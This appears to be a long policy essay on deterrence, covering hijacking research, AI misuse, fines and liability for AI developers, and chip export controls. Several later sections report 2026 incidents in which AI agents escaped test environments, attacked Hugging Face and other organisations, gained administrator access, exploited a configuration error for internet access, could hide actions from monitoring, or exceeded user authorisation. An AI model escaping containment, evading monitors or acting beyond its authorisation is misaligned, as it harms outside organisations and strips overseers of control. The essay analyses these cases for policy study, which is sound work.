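The 1972 order to tighten screening did not reduce hijackings from US airports, the only places it applied. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers noticed metal detectors more than the earlier checks. But hijackings from other countries fell after the order, which suggests that something else was changing at the same time. Some of the fall after 1973 may also have had other causes.

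Hijackers seem to have learned from one another. New attempts became more frequent after a run of successful hijackings, but not after a run of attempts in general. After the 1973 measures, the estimated chance that a hijacking from a US airport would succeed fell from 30 to 5 per cent, so there were fewer successes to imitate.

Dugan and colleagues analysed terrorist hijackings separately because they expected terrorists to care less about arrest. In their summary, they report that the measures reduced other hijackings but not terrorist ones, but the evidence for that contrast is weak. With only 123 terrorist cases, the estimated fall of 47 per cent has a margin of error running from a fall of 76 per cent to a rise of 17 per cent. The difference between terrorists and other hijackers was not statistically significant either, and they acknowledge that it gives their hypothesis only weak support.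 Terrorists may have ignored the measures, or there may have been too few cases to reveal a real effect.

### An earlier estimate

William Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978) applied Becker's economic model to American cases. The police caught 15 per cent of hijackers within a year in 1968 and all of them from 1973 to 1976. Landes found fewer hijackings when the chance of arrest was higher, when arrested hijackers were more likely to go to prison, and when sentences were longer. He also considered whether hijacking was a worldwide fad that died out. If so, the rise in American arrests should have coincided with as large a drop in foreign hijackings as in American ones, but it did not.

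Landes then estimated that there would have been between 41 and 60 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976, on top of the 11 that took place, if searches had not been compulsory and the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level. A little over half of the reduction came from searching people before they boarded, and the rest from the greater chance of arrest once a hijacking had begun. He estimated that the searches cost between $3.2 million and $9.3 million, in 1974 dollars, for each hijacking deterred.

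His finding on sentence length is hard to reconcile with Nagin's review. Sentence lengths, arrests and airport security all increased within a few years of one another, so he may be attributing to longer sentences an effect that came from the other two.

### Punishment or denial?

Metal detectors worked largely by denial, since someone who can't bring a gun aboard will struggle to take over an aircraft. Landes points out that a search also makes a hijacker's claim to have a bomb less convincing. But a passenger caught with a gun at the gate also faced arrest, particularly with a police officer standing there.

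Cuba's law also combined punishment with the loss of a benefit, because hijackers faced prison instead of the free life in Cuba that many of them wanted. Dugan and colleagues classify the law as a more severe punishment, although it also made punishment more certain. Longer prison sentences in the United States are the clearest case of punishment alone, and the evidence that they deter is the weakest.

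The ransom hijackers who copied Cooper faced both kinds of deterrence. Seventeen tried to escape by parachute, and all failed. The 11 who went to prison received an average of 43 years. Manufacturers modified the aircraft so the rear door would not open in flight, which made jumping much more dangerous. The attempts had stopped by the end of 1972, but we can't tell from the record whether the threat of prison or the danger of jumping did more to stop them.

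A common objection to denial is that offenders switch to something else. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, examined terrorist groups that had attacked aircraft or airports before airports introduced metal detectors. They found signs that groups switched to other kinds of attack, but also that the benefits of the detectors spread to targets they did not protect. In the studies of police patrols that Nagin reviews, little crime moved to nearby streets. Switching may be easier in AI, because a user refused by one service can try another within minutes or download a model that no provider monitors.

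### Thieves of AI models and secrets

An arrest would ruin the career and reputation of an engineer who copies his employer's model weights. Judging by Nagin's evidence, a company would deter him more by recording who copies which files, and telling its staff that it does so, than a legislature would by raising his sentence from ten years to twenty. Limiting how many people can copy the files, a form of denial, would also stop some people who do not expect to be caught.

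The threat of punishment is much weaker if the thief can move to a country that welcomes him. Like a hijacker who landed in Havana before October 1970, he then has what he wanted and nobody there is willing to arrest him. Raising the sentence at home makes little difference. The government that shelters him could arrest him or send him back, as Cuba agreed to do with hijackers, but it has little reason to if it wants the stolen model.

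Hackers who work for a foreign state are initially beyond the reach of the victim country's police. *Digital Deterrence Through Financial Controls*, a 2025 note in the *William & Mary Law Review*, examines US attempts to stop Chinese state-sponsored hacking. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a company it linked to the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon. That March the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese contract hackers and law enforcement officers. The note concludes that charges, sanctions and export controls have had limited success. Prosecutors have to trace an attack to a named person and then take that person into custody, and officials struggle to keep the sanctions lists up to date.

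A great deal of hacking continues despite the charges, but because of the selection effect, this does not prove that they deterred nobody. Some hackers also have more to lose from an American indictment than others. China uses private contractors as well as soldiers and intelligence officers, and a contractor who hopes to travel or work abroad has more to fear than a soldier following orders.

The note recommends using money-laundering laws to cut off the funds that pay for hackers, software flaws and servers. This would shift the threat of punishment to banks and other facilitators, and might obstruct the hackers even if it did not deter them.

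### Criminals who use AI for profit

Fraudsters and extortionists want money and the freedom to spend it, so they have reason to fear prison. AI may help them attack many more victims, which raises their total risk of being caught if each attempt gives the police a separate chance to identify them. With a 0.1 per cent chance of being identified per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of being identified at least once. This higher risk of identification doesn't help deter him if his own government ignores his crimes against foreigners.

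Western governments have therefore tried sanctions that freeze assets and ban travel. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Sanctions*, the United States created its cyber sanctions programme in 2015, and the European Union imposed its first cyber sanctions in 2020, against six people and three organisations. In February 2023 the United States and Britain sanctioned seven Russian members of Trickbot, a criminal group they blamed for ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

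Robert Hannigan, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said sanctions have a limited direct effect on people in Russia, but he thought they made it harder to launder the profits. The FBI has occasionally arrested cybercriminals who travelled to other countries. Victims can also be punished for paying a sanctioned group, which may reduce what attackers earn. Brian Honan, a security consultant, doubted that this would necessarily deter attackers, because victims may still decide to pay. All of this is expert opinion, without a measure of how many attacks sanctions prevented.

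Criminals who use a commercial AI service may leave payment details and a record of their requests, which create another opportunity for detection. A provider that reviews those records could act as one of Nagin's sentinels. Closing an account is a trivial penalty, but the provider can do it quickly and without knowing the user's real name or country. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer avoids both the provider's review and the risk of losing an account.

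### Lone actors who want mass harm

Some people want to kill as many others as they can, belong to no organisation and perhaps do not intend to survive. The threat of a sentence for the attack does not deter someone who expects to die in it, but the threat of arrest during preparation could, because he would lose both his freedom and the chance to attack.

Suppose that an attack is worth 1,000 to such a person, that it has a 30 per cent chance of success if nobody stops him, and that early arrest would cost him 100. If *d* is the chance that the police stop him in time, preparing the attack is worth

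300(1 − *d*) − 100*d*.

He gives up only if *d* is at least 75 per cent. At 50 per cent the attempt is worth 100, so he goes ahead. Doubling the penalty for preparation would not deter him, because the attempt would still be worth 50.

Now suppose there are ten people like him. If each has a 50 per cent chance of being detected early, the threat deters none of them, but the police can still expect to stop five. Detecting preparations can therefore prevent attacks even when deterrence fails, whereas a longer sentence prevents an attack only if it deters someone. This difference matters more as the harm grows. A 61 per cent fall in hijackings was a great success, but the same fall in attacks that could each kill thousands would leave an intolerable number of attacks.

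Lone attackers may still respond to the risk of arrest. Landes reports that 15 of the 60 hijackers caught before 1973 went to mental institutions, compared with 2 of the 12 caught from 1973 to 1976. If mentally ill hijackers had ignored the greater chance of arrest, their share should have risen as other people were deterred. Their share did not rise, but 12 cases are very few, and most of these hijackers were not trying to cause mass death.

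Early detection is harder for AI than for aircraft. Metal detectors find guns, which few passengers have an innocent reason to carry, and Landes put the cost of the searches at about 26 cents per passenger. Many people have good reasons to ask an AI model about viruses or software flaws. If ten of a service's 10 million users wanted to cause mass harm, a filter that flagged all ten along with 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged user in 1,000 would be dangerous. A flag could be reasonable grounds for a provider to refuse a request or ask for more information, but it would not be enough for the police to arrest anyone.

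### What should the law forbid?

Much AI misuse is already criminal under general laws. American prosecutors often charge hackers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the laws against wire fraud, and breaking into a network is still a crime when done with an AI model. A separate crime of AI misuse would mostly lengthen sentences, which is the least promising way to deter, according to Nagin's evidence. The new law might do more good if it also covered preparation, so that the police could act before anyone was hurt.

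A ban on possessing dangerous models would apply earlier still. It could deter companies and universities, which have premises to inspect and staff who might report them. Even a very long prison sentence might hardly deter someone with a downloaded model at home, because they are so unlikely to be caught. The law would also need to define clearly which models are dangerous, or careful people would give up lawful research.

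A ban on releasing dangerous model weights is more likely to deter developers who publish under their own names than anonymous leakers, because the authorities would know at once which developers to charge. In either case the threat has to work before publication, since other people can copy the weights within hours and punishing whoever released them would not recover the copies.

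## Do fines and liability deter AI companies?

A company that trains advanced AI models looks easier to deter than a hacker or a lone attacker. It has offices, bank accounts and records that a court can demand, and it expects to still be in business when a delayed penalty arrives. It also depends on investors who pay for its chips, customers who can change suppliers, and engineers who can leave for a rival.

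Companies in other industries have just as much to lose and still break the law. Sometimes the fine is smaller than the profit, and sometimes the harm is so large that the company could never pay for it. AI developers are also hard to deter because some of their leaders believe the world will be safer if they build the most powerful models first.

### What the laws threaten

The European Union's AI Act has the heaviest fines. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These providers have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since that date, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models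 and restrict their access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it, and dropped its liability provisions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was also weakened. The legislature first passed it with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final version reduced these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

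| Law | Maximum penalty | For a company with $20 billion of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $600 million |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million | $1.4 billion |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

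The higher European rate applies to uses of AI that the EU bans. Since 2 December 2026 these have included apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A large company that sold such an app would therefore risk a fine more than twice as large as the fine for neglecting the safety of a model that can attack computer networks.

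### When a violation pays

A developer with a turnover of $20 billion faces a fine of at most $600 million under Article 101. If it thinks it has a 25 per cent chance of paying the full amount, the expected penalty is $150 million, and it can expect to profit from any violation worth more than that.

Many violations could be worth as much to the company as the expected fine. The company takes in about $1.67 billion a month. If proper safety testing would delay a new model and reduce profits by about $150 million, or 9 per cent of one month's turnover, the company would roughly break even by skipping the tests. Under the Californian law, the same 25 per cent chance of a $1 million fine amounts to an expected fine of $250,000, which the company takes in about every seven minutes.

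A legislature can avoid this problem by tying the penalty to the size of the project. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have done so for violations that caused harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, that would have been $100 million.

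Losing a market can cost far more than a fine. Suppose Europe provides a fifth of the company's turnover, or $4 billion a year, and half of that is profit. A year's exclusion would cost the company $2 billion, so a 10 per cent chance of exclusion adds $200 million to the expected penalty. Suppose a proven violation would also drive away customers worth $1 billion in profit. A 25 per cent chance of that adds $250 million. Together with the expected fine, this brings the expected penalty to $600 million, and the violation must be worth more than that for the company to gain from it. The fine accounts for only a quarter of the deterrent.

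The company may doubt both of the larger threats, exclusion from the European market and the loss of customers. Excluding a popular model would hurt the European businesses that use it, so the Commission may be more reluctant to do that than to impose a fine. Customers will leave only if they hear about the violation, care about it and have a better alternative. A bank that uses a model to summarise documents has good reason to worry about invented figures, but less reason to worry that a stranger might use the same model to make a weapon.

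Trout (2025) similarly argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competition already pushes developers to fix frequent faults that customers notice, because fixing them increases sales. But competition gives developers little reason to spend money preventing rare catastrophes, since a company that prevents one gains no obvious advantage over its rivals.

### Harm larger than the company

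Courts can also order a company to compensate the people it harms. In principle, this matches the penalty to the damage without anyone setting a fine in advance. But a company cannot pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) called parties that cannot pay all they legally owe "judgment proof" and studied how this inability to pay changes the care they take.

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $100 million would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. The precaution would prevent $400 million of expected harm, four times its cost. But if the company is liable for any harm it causes and has only $2 billion in assets, the precaution would save it an expected 0.8 per cent of $2 billion, or $16 million. The company does better financially if it skips the precaution and risks bankruptcy. It would buy the precaution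 only if its assets exceeded $12.5 billion.

The result is slightly better if the company is liable only for negligence, that is, for failing to take reasonable care. Buying the precaution then removes its liability and saves it 1 per cent of its assets, so assets of $10 billion are enough. But negligence is hard to apply to AI, because a court has to decide what reasonable care was for a technology that changes every few months.

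Trout asked which AI developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, a figure chosen because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic could only if investors supplied more money after a disaster. This assessment was based on the companies' finances in mid-2025. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A $20 billion judgment would probably not ruin either company now, but a disaster that killed many thousands of people could cost far more.

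The usual remedies are to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that both can keep out small companies whose work would have been worthwhile. He also found that requiring insurance leads companies to take more care when the insurer can observe how careful they are, but weakens their incentive to take care when it can't, because the insurer will pay for the accident.

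Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours compulsory insurance limited to catastrophes. He wants a single specialised insurer, perhaps owned by the developers themselves, that inspects its members and pays for safety research. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) instead proposes less liability for developers that join an approved private scheme, protecting them from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models.

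Ball's proposal would protect developers from lawsuits, but it would also create a new threat, because a developer that broke the scheme's rules could lose that protection. Trager and Zagorcheva similarly advised that a state grant rebel groups something valuable that it can take back. The protection is valuable only if developers fear lawsuits, and a developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it with or without the protection has less reason to want it.

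### Fines, inspections and prison in other industries

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. It compared new laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and mixtures of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and its effect varied with the type of study. Mixtures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. The review recommends regular inspections combined with some cooperation or education, backed by other measures.

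This evidence is useful but fairly weak. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which rates research reviews, has low confidence in the article by Schell-Busey and colleagues, though it has high confidence in a longer review by largely the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014). The criminologist John Braithwaite welcomed the article but thought most of the tests it relied on had limits (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016). The lack of a significant average effect from punishment also doesn't show that fines never work, since many of the fines studied may have been too small or too rare to deter.

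Environmental fines sometimes work very well. In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that an additional fine cut water pollution violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the reduction came from mills that had not been fined, which seem to have concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

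These mills had to measure and report their discharges every month, so the regulator usually knew who had broken the limit, and the mills were mainly unsure whether it would act. An AI developer that neglects a safety test produces no comparable figure. A large fine on one developer might convince others that the Commission will punish violations it discovers, without convincing them that it will discover theirs.

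Price-fixing is harder to detect, and the penalties for it look too low. One study estimated that American authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of catching a cartel in any given year. In 2012 John Connor and Robert Lande estimated that American penalties, including damages and prison, were only 9 to 21 per cent of the level needed to deter cartels adequately. These estimates depend on guesses about undetected cartels, but penalties would still be too low even if the estimates were fairly far off.

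Data-protection law is the closest model for the AI Act, since it also sets fines as a share of turnover. Few good studies examine whether these fines deter companies. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, only about 1 per cent of Meta's revenue. It also ordered Meta to stop the transfers, which could have cost the company much more. Two months later, before the order took full effect, the EU approved a new agreement that made such transfers lawful. A company could reasonably conclude that governments find ways to avoid imposing the most disruptive penalty.

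There is good experimental evidence that workplace safety inspections reduce injuries. California chooses some workplaces for inspection at random, and in 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported that these had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs than similar workplaces that were not chosen. Some of this reduction may come from fear of a fine, and some from managers learning about hazards they had missed.

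More inspections don't always deter violations. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for the regulator to inspect a random group of factories about twice as often. The inspectors found more violations, but average pollution hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserved its heavy penalties for the worst polluters, so a factory with moderate violations was unlikely to face one. An AI regulator that could test models but seldom penalised the violations it found might also have little effect on how companies behave.

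Prison threatens executives in a way that fines may not, because a company can pay an executive's fine for him. American competition prosecutors have reported that some cartels operated profitably in other countries but stayed out of the United States because their executives feared prison. That would be a clear case of deterrence, since the cartels had the means to expand. But the account comes from the prosecutors themselves, and better evidence on personal liability is hard to find. Article 101 and SB 53 impose their fines on developers, so an executive who approves a reckless launch may have collected his bonus and left before the company pays.

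### Rivals and the wish to be first

A developer that delays a model for safety may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A start-up that spends more than it earns may also lose its investors if it falls behind. Trout thinks these pressures matter more than the risk of a judgment too large to pay. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, though this is an untested intuition.

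AI company leaders may believe that far more than profit is at stake. Trout points out that the heads of the leading companies describe advanced AI as a turning point for humanity. Some have also said it could end in disaster. A leader who holds both views and trusts himself more than his competitors may think it is dangerous to comply with a safety rule that slows only his own company.

Suppose the leaders of the $20 billion company value winning the race at $100 billion, and think that obeying a rule would cut their chance of winning by 5 percentage points and raise a less careful rival's by the same amount. They would then expect obeying to cost them $5 billion. With a 25 per cent chance of punishment, the fine would have to be $20 billion to deter them, which is the company's entire turnover for a year.

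If the rule slows the rival just as much, a company can obey it without losing the lead, and an ordinary fine may be enough. A penalty that every serious competitor expects to face can therefore deter a company even when a larger penalty aimed only at that company would not. The belief also suits people who would profit from winning. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they sincerely hold it or are using it as an excuse, but the calculation is the same either way.

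### The first enforcement

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, within a month of gaining its powers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

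The second set is informative because providers have had to publish summaries since August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them for not doing so. Some of the 30 may not have had to comply yet, since models on the market before that date have until August 2027. If many of the others publish their summaries now, the threat of a fine will be a likely reason. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This should make violations easier to detect.

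American enforcement began after an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight.

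California's new AI law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, and State Senator Scott Wiener called settling for a narrower law a mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had separately claimed that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The state's suit instead relies on much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

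California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant in its suit against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing, counting a very large number of separate communications as violations.

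California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profit from the alleged misconduct. On its own, this is a weak deterrent. If a violation earns $500 million and the company has a 25 per cent chance of having to return it all, its expected profit is still $375 million. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more, particularly if the order slowed it down while its rivals carried on.

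OpenAI did not plan the Hugging Face attack, so no threat could have deterred it. A penalty can still deter careless testing if it depends on how careful the company was. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If developers conclude that they will be sued for accidents however careful they were, or for reporting them, they will have less reason to be careful and more reason to stay quiet about accidents.

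The suit is still some evidence that a government will punish a company it depends on. AI investment helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times, and OpenAI is one of the two companies linked to about half of it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice within three months of the attack. The first pause, in August, lasted two weeks and affected the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

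OpenAI said it used the second pause to strengthen its security. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Three weeks after training resumed, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

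No law required either pause. The August pause came before California announced its formal investigation in September, and both pauses came before the lawsuit. OpenAI could still have expected legal trouble. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the leading AI companies. OpenAI also eventually had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations might sue or cancel a contract.

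Self-protection explains the pauses at least as well. California alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. That would give the company good reason to stop and repair its defences even if nobody threatened to punish it. Both pauses were short, and the second ended once OpenAI was satisfied with its repairs, which fits fixing a fault better than giving up a forbidden capability.

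Anthropic's behaviour supports the same conclusion. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had also escaped from test environments and broken into three outside organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. California had not sued Anthropic, and the two companies reacted similarly to similar accidents, although OpenAI went on to face a much more serious legal threat. But the federal investigation covered both companies, so the comparison can't rule out fear of regulators as a motive.

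Developers also held back finished or nearly finished models. Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. These decisions probably cost more than an 11-day pause. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and business customers would have complained whatever the law was.

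Bonta, California's attorney general, disputes that OpenAI has been careful and blames the July attack on a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. The pauses don't disprove this, since they came after the accidents. Evidence that a threatened sanction had deterred OpenAI could include, for example, internal messages in which managers dropped a risky test because of what a regulator might do.

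### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, voluntarily committed the company to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

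The company argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Critics answered that a promise to stop is most needed when competition is fierce, which is when the new policy no longer applies. The newsletter Transformer called the change the end of voluntary pauses.

Both sides have a point. A pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals catch up within months. But Anthropic had set its own rule, and the only penalty for breaking it was damage to its reputation with staff, customers and the public. The company rewrote the rule before it had to choose between obeying and breaking it, which made that choice much less damaging. A law can also be weakened, as the smaller penalties in New York show, but a company has to persuade a legislature first.

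The new policy also states the condition that the earlier example assumed, which is that Anthropic will stop only if stopping does not hand the lead to someone else. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate the pace of their work, and Altman agreed that they should slow down. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing, though Engadget notes that OpenAI had previously opposed the bill. A company has good reason to ask for rules that bind its rivals if it wants to be careful, or if it expects new rules anyway and wants to help write them.

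### Staff, customers and investors

Staff have more power over AI developers than over most companies, because their skills are scarce and California law does not let employers enforce noncompete agreements. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and he returned within days.

That episode shows that staff can force a decision, but they used their power to restore a chief executive the board no longer trusted. Many employees also own shares, so a delayed model or a large fine costs them money. Investors have a similar interest, and may punish a company for falling behind as well as for an accident that ruins its reputation. Like the supporters of an armed group, employees and investors restrain a company only if they object to what it is doing.

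Customers are more likely to push for reliability than for less powerful models. A government department or a bank can refuse to buy from a developer whose agents have broken into other organisations, or demand an outside audit before signing. Losing such a contract could be a stronger sanction than a fine, because the buyer doesn't have to prove a violation and can act within weeks. But buyers mainly protect themselves, so they leave the rarest and worst harms to the law.

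Individual employees can help enforce the rules even when most of their colleagues want to go faster. An engineer may know that the company skipped a test or hid an incident, and both SB 53 and the AI Office's whistleblower channel give employees a way to report it. In the example of the $20 billion company, if the chance of paying the Commission's full fine rose from 25 to 50 per cent because managers expected someone to talk, a violation would have to be worth $300 million instead of $150 million to justify the risk.

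## Have US sanctions deterred Chinese AI developers and chip smugglers?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Anyone who evades the restrictions risks a fine, prison or a place on a trade blacklist. The policy is meant to deny chips to Chinese developers and to deter dealers, exporters and data-centre owners from supplying them illegally.

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of high-end AI computing at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. Export controls probably explain part of this gap, though American companies also spend more. But a shortage of chips is evidence of deterrence only if smugglers could have supplied more and chose not to.

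### Licences, lists and frozen assets

Most of the restrictions require exporters to get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security before sending certain chips to certain places or customers. The Bureau has confirmed that the rules for advanced chips also cover companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, in guidance described in CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rules by building a data centre in Malaysia.

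The Bureau of Industry and Security can loosen the rules by changing how it reviews license applications. Until January 2026, it presumed it would deny applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review.

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), officials can add a party if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This requires much less proof than a criminal prosecution. Once a party is listed, exporters need a licence to send it anything covered by American export rules, and the Bureau usually refuses.

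Asset-blocking sanctions are harsher. They freeze any property the target has within American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to do business with it. They also apply automatically to any company at least half owned by the target. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security similarly extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed entities. Six weeks later, its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the change until November 2026.

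### Three companies on the list

The United States listed Sugon, a Chinese server maker, in 2019. Its executives then formed Nettrix, which took over Sugon's technology and its relationships with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. The United States did not list Nettrix until March 2025. TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* describes a similar case involving Inspur, another server maker, listed in 2023. Intel and IBM soon resumed business with Inspur's subsidiaries, and the United States took two years to list six of them.

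The threat seems to have had some effect on the American suppliers. They avoided the listed companies but dealt with related companies that were not listed, as a firm would if it feared the penalty but didn't share the government's aim.

The Bureau listed the AI developer Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu called the decision baseless and said it would not substantially affect its business. Within two months it had raised money from funds backed by Chinese local governments, and a year later it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong. The law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that by October 2026, American officials were alleging that Z.ai and its rival Moonshot had models with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos. The officials said these models were only "weeks away" from the American frontier.

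Moonshot was not on the list, so the comparison provides no evidence that listing held Zhipu back. One likely reason is that the licence rules already kept both companies from buying the best chips, so listing added few restrictions for Zhipu. Listing has mattered more since January 2026, because Moonshot can apply for H200s with some chance of approval, while Zhipu can expect a refusal.

A better test of deterrence would be whether other Chinese developers turned down military work to stay off the list. Just Security reports that the Chinese military has signed dozens of contracts for systems built on models from DeepSeek, another developer. But contractors can use DeepSeek's published weights without the company's help, so the contracts don't show whether DeepSeek itself was willing to do military work.

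### What a smuggler can expect

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000.

Prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations by November 2026, in cases that the government said involved billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. All the cases date from President Trump's second term, which began in January 2025. Suppose they involve $3 billion of chips at $40,000 each, and that smuggling continued at the same rate for two years.

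| Chips smuggled each year | Value over two years | Share covered by criminal charges |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.8 billion | More than 100%, so this estimate is too low |
| 140,000 | $11.2 billion | 27% |
| 300,000 | $24 billion | 12.5% |

These shares are higher than one might expect from 17 defendants because a few of the cases are very large. But not everyone charged is within reach of an American court or will be convicted. If half of the cases end in punishment, the chance of punishment is about 6 to 14 per cent per chip, so 10 per cent is a reasonable working figure.

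The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that smuggled servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips sold in China for up to about $490,000, roughly 50 per cent more than in the United States. That is about $60,000 a chip, including a markup of about $20,000. The Bureau can fine an exporter up to twice the value of the transaction, or $120,000 on a $60,000 chip. If the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, the expected fine is $12,000, which is $8,000 less than the markup. The chance would have to be about 17 per cent for the expected fine alone to equal the markup.

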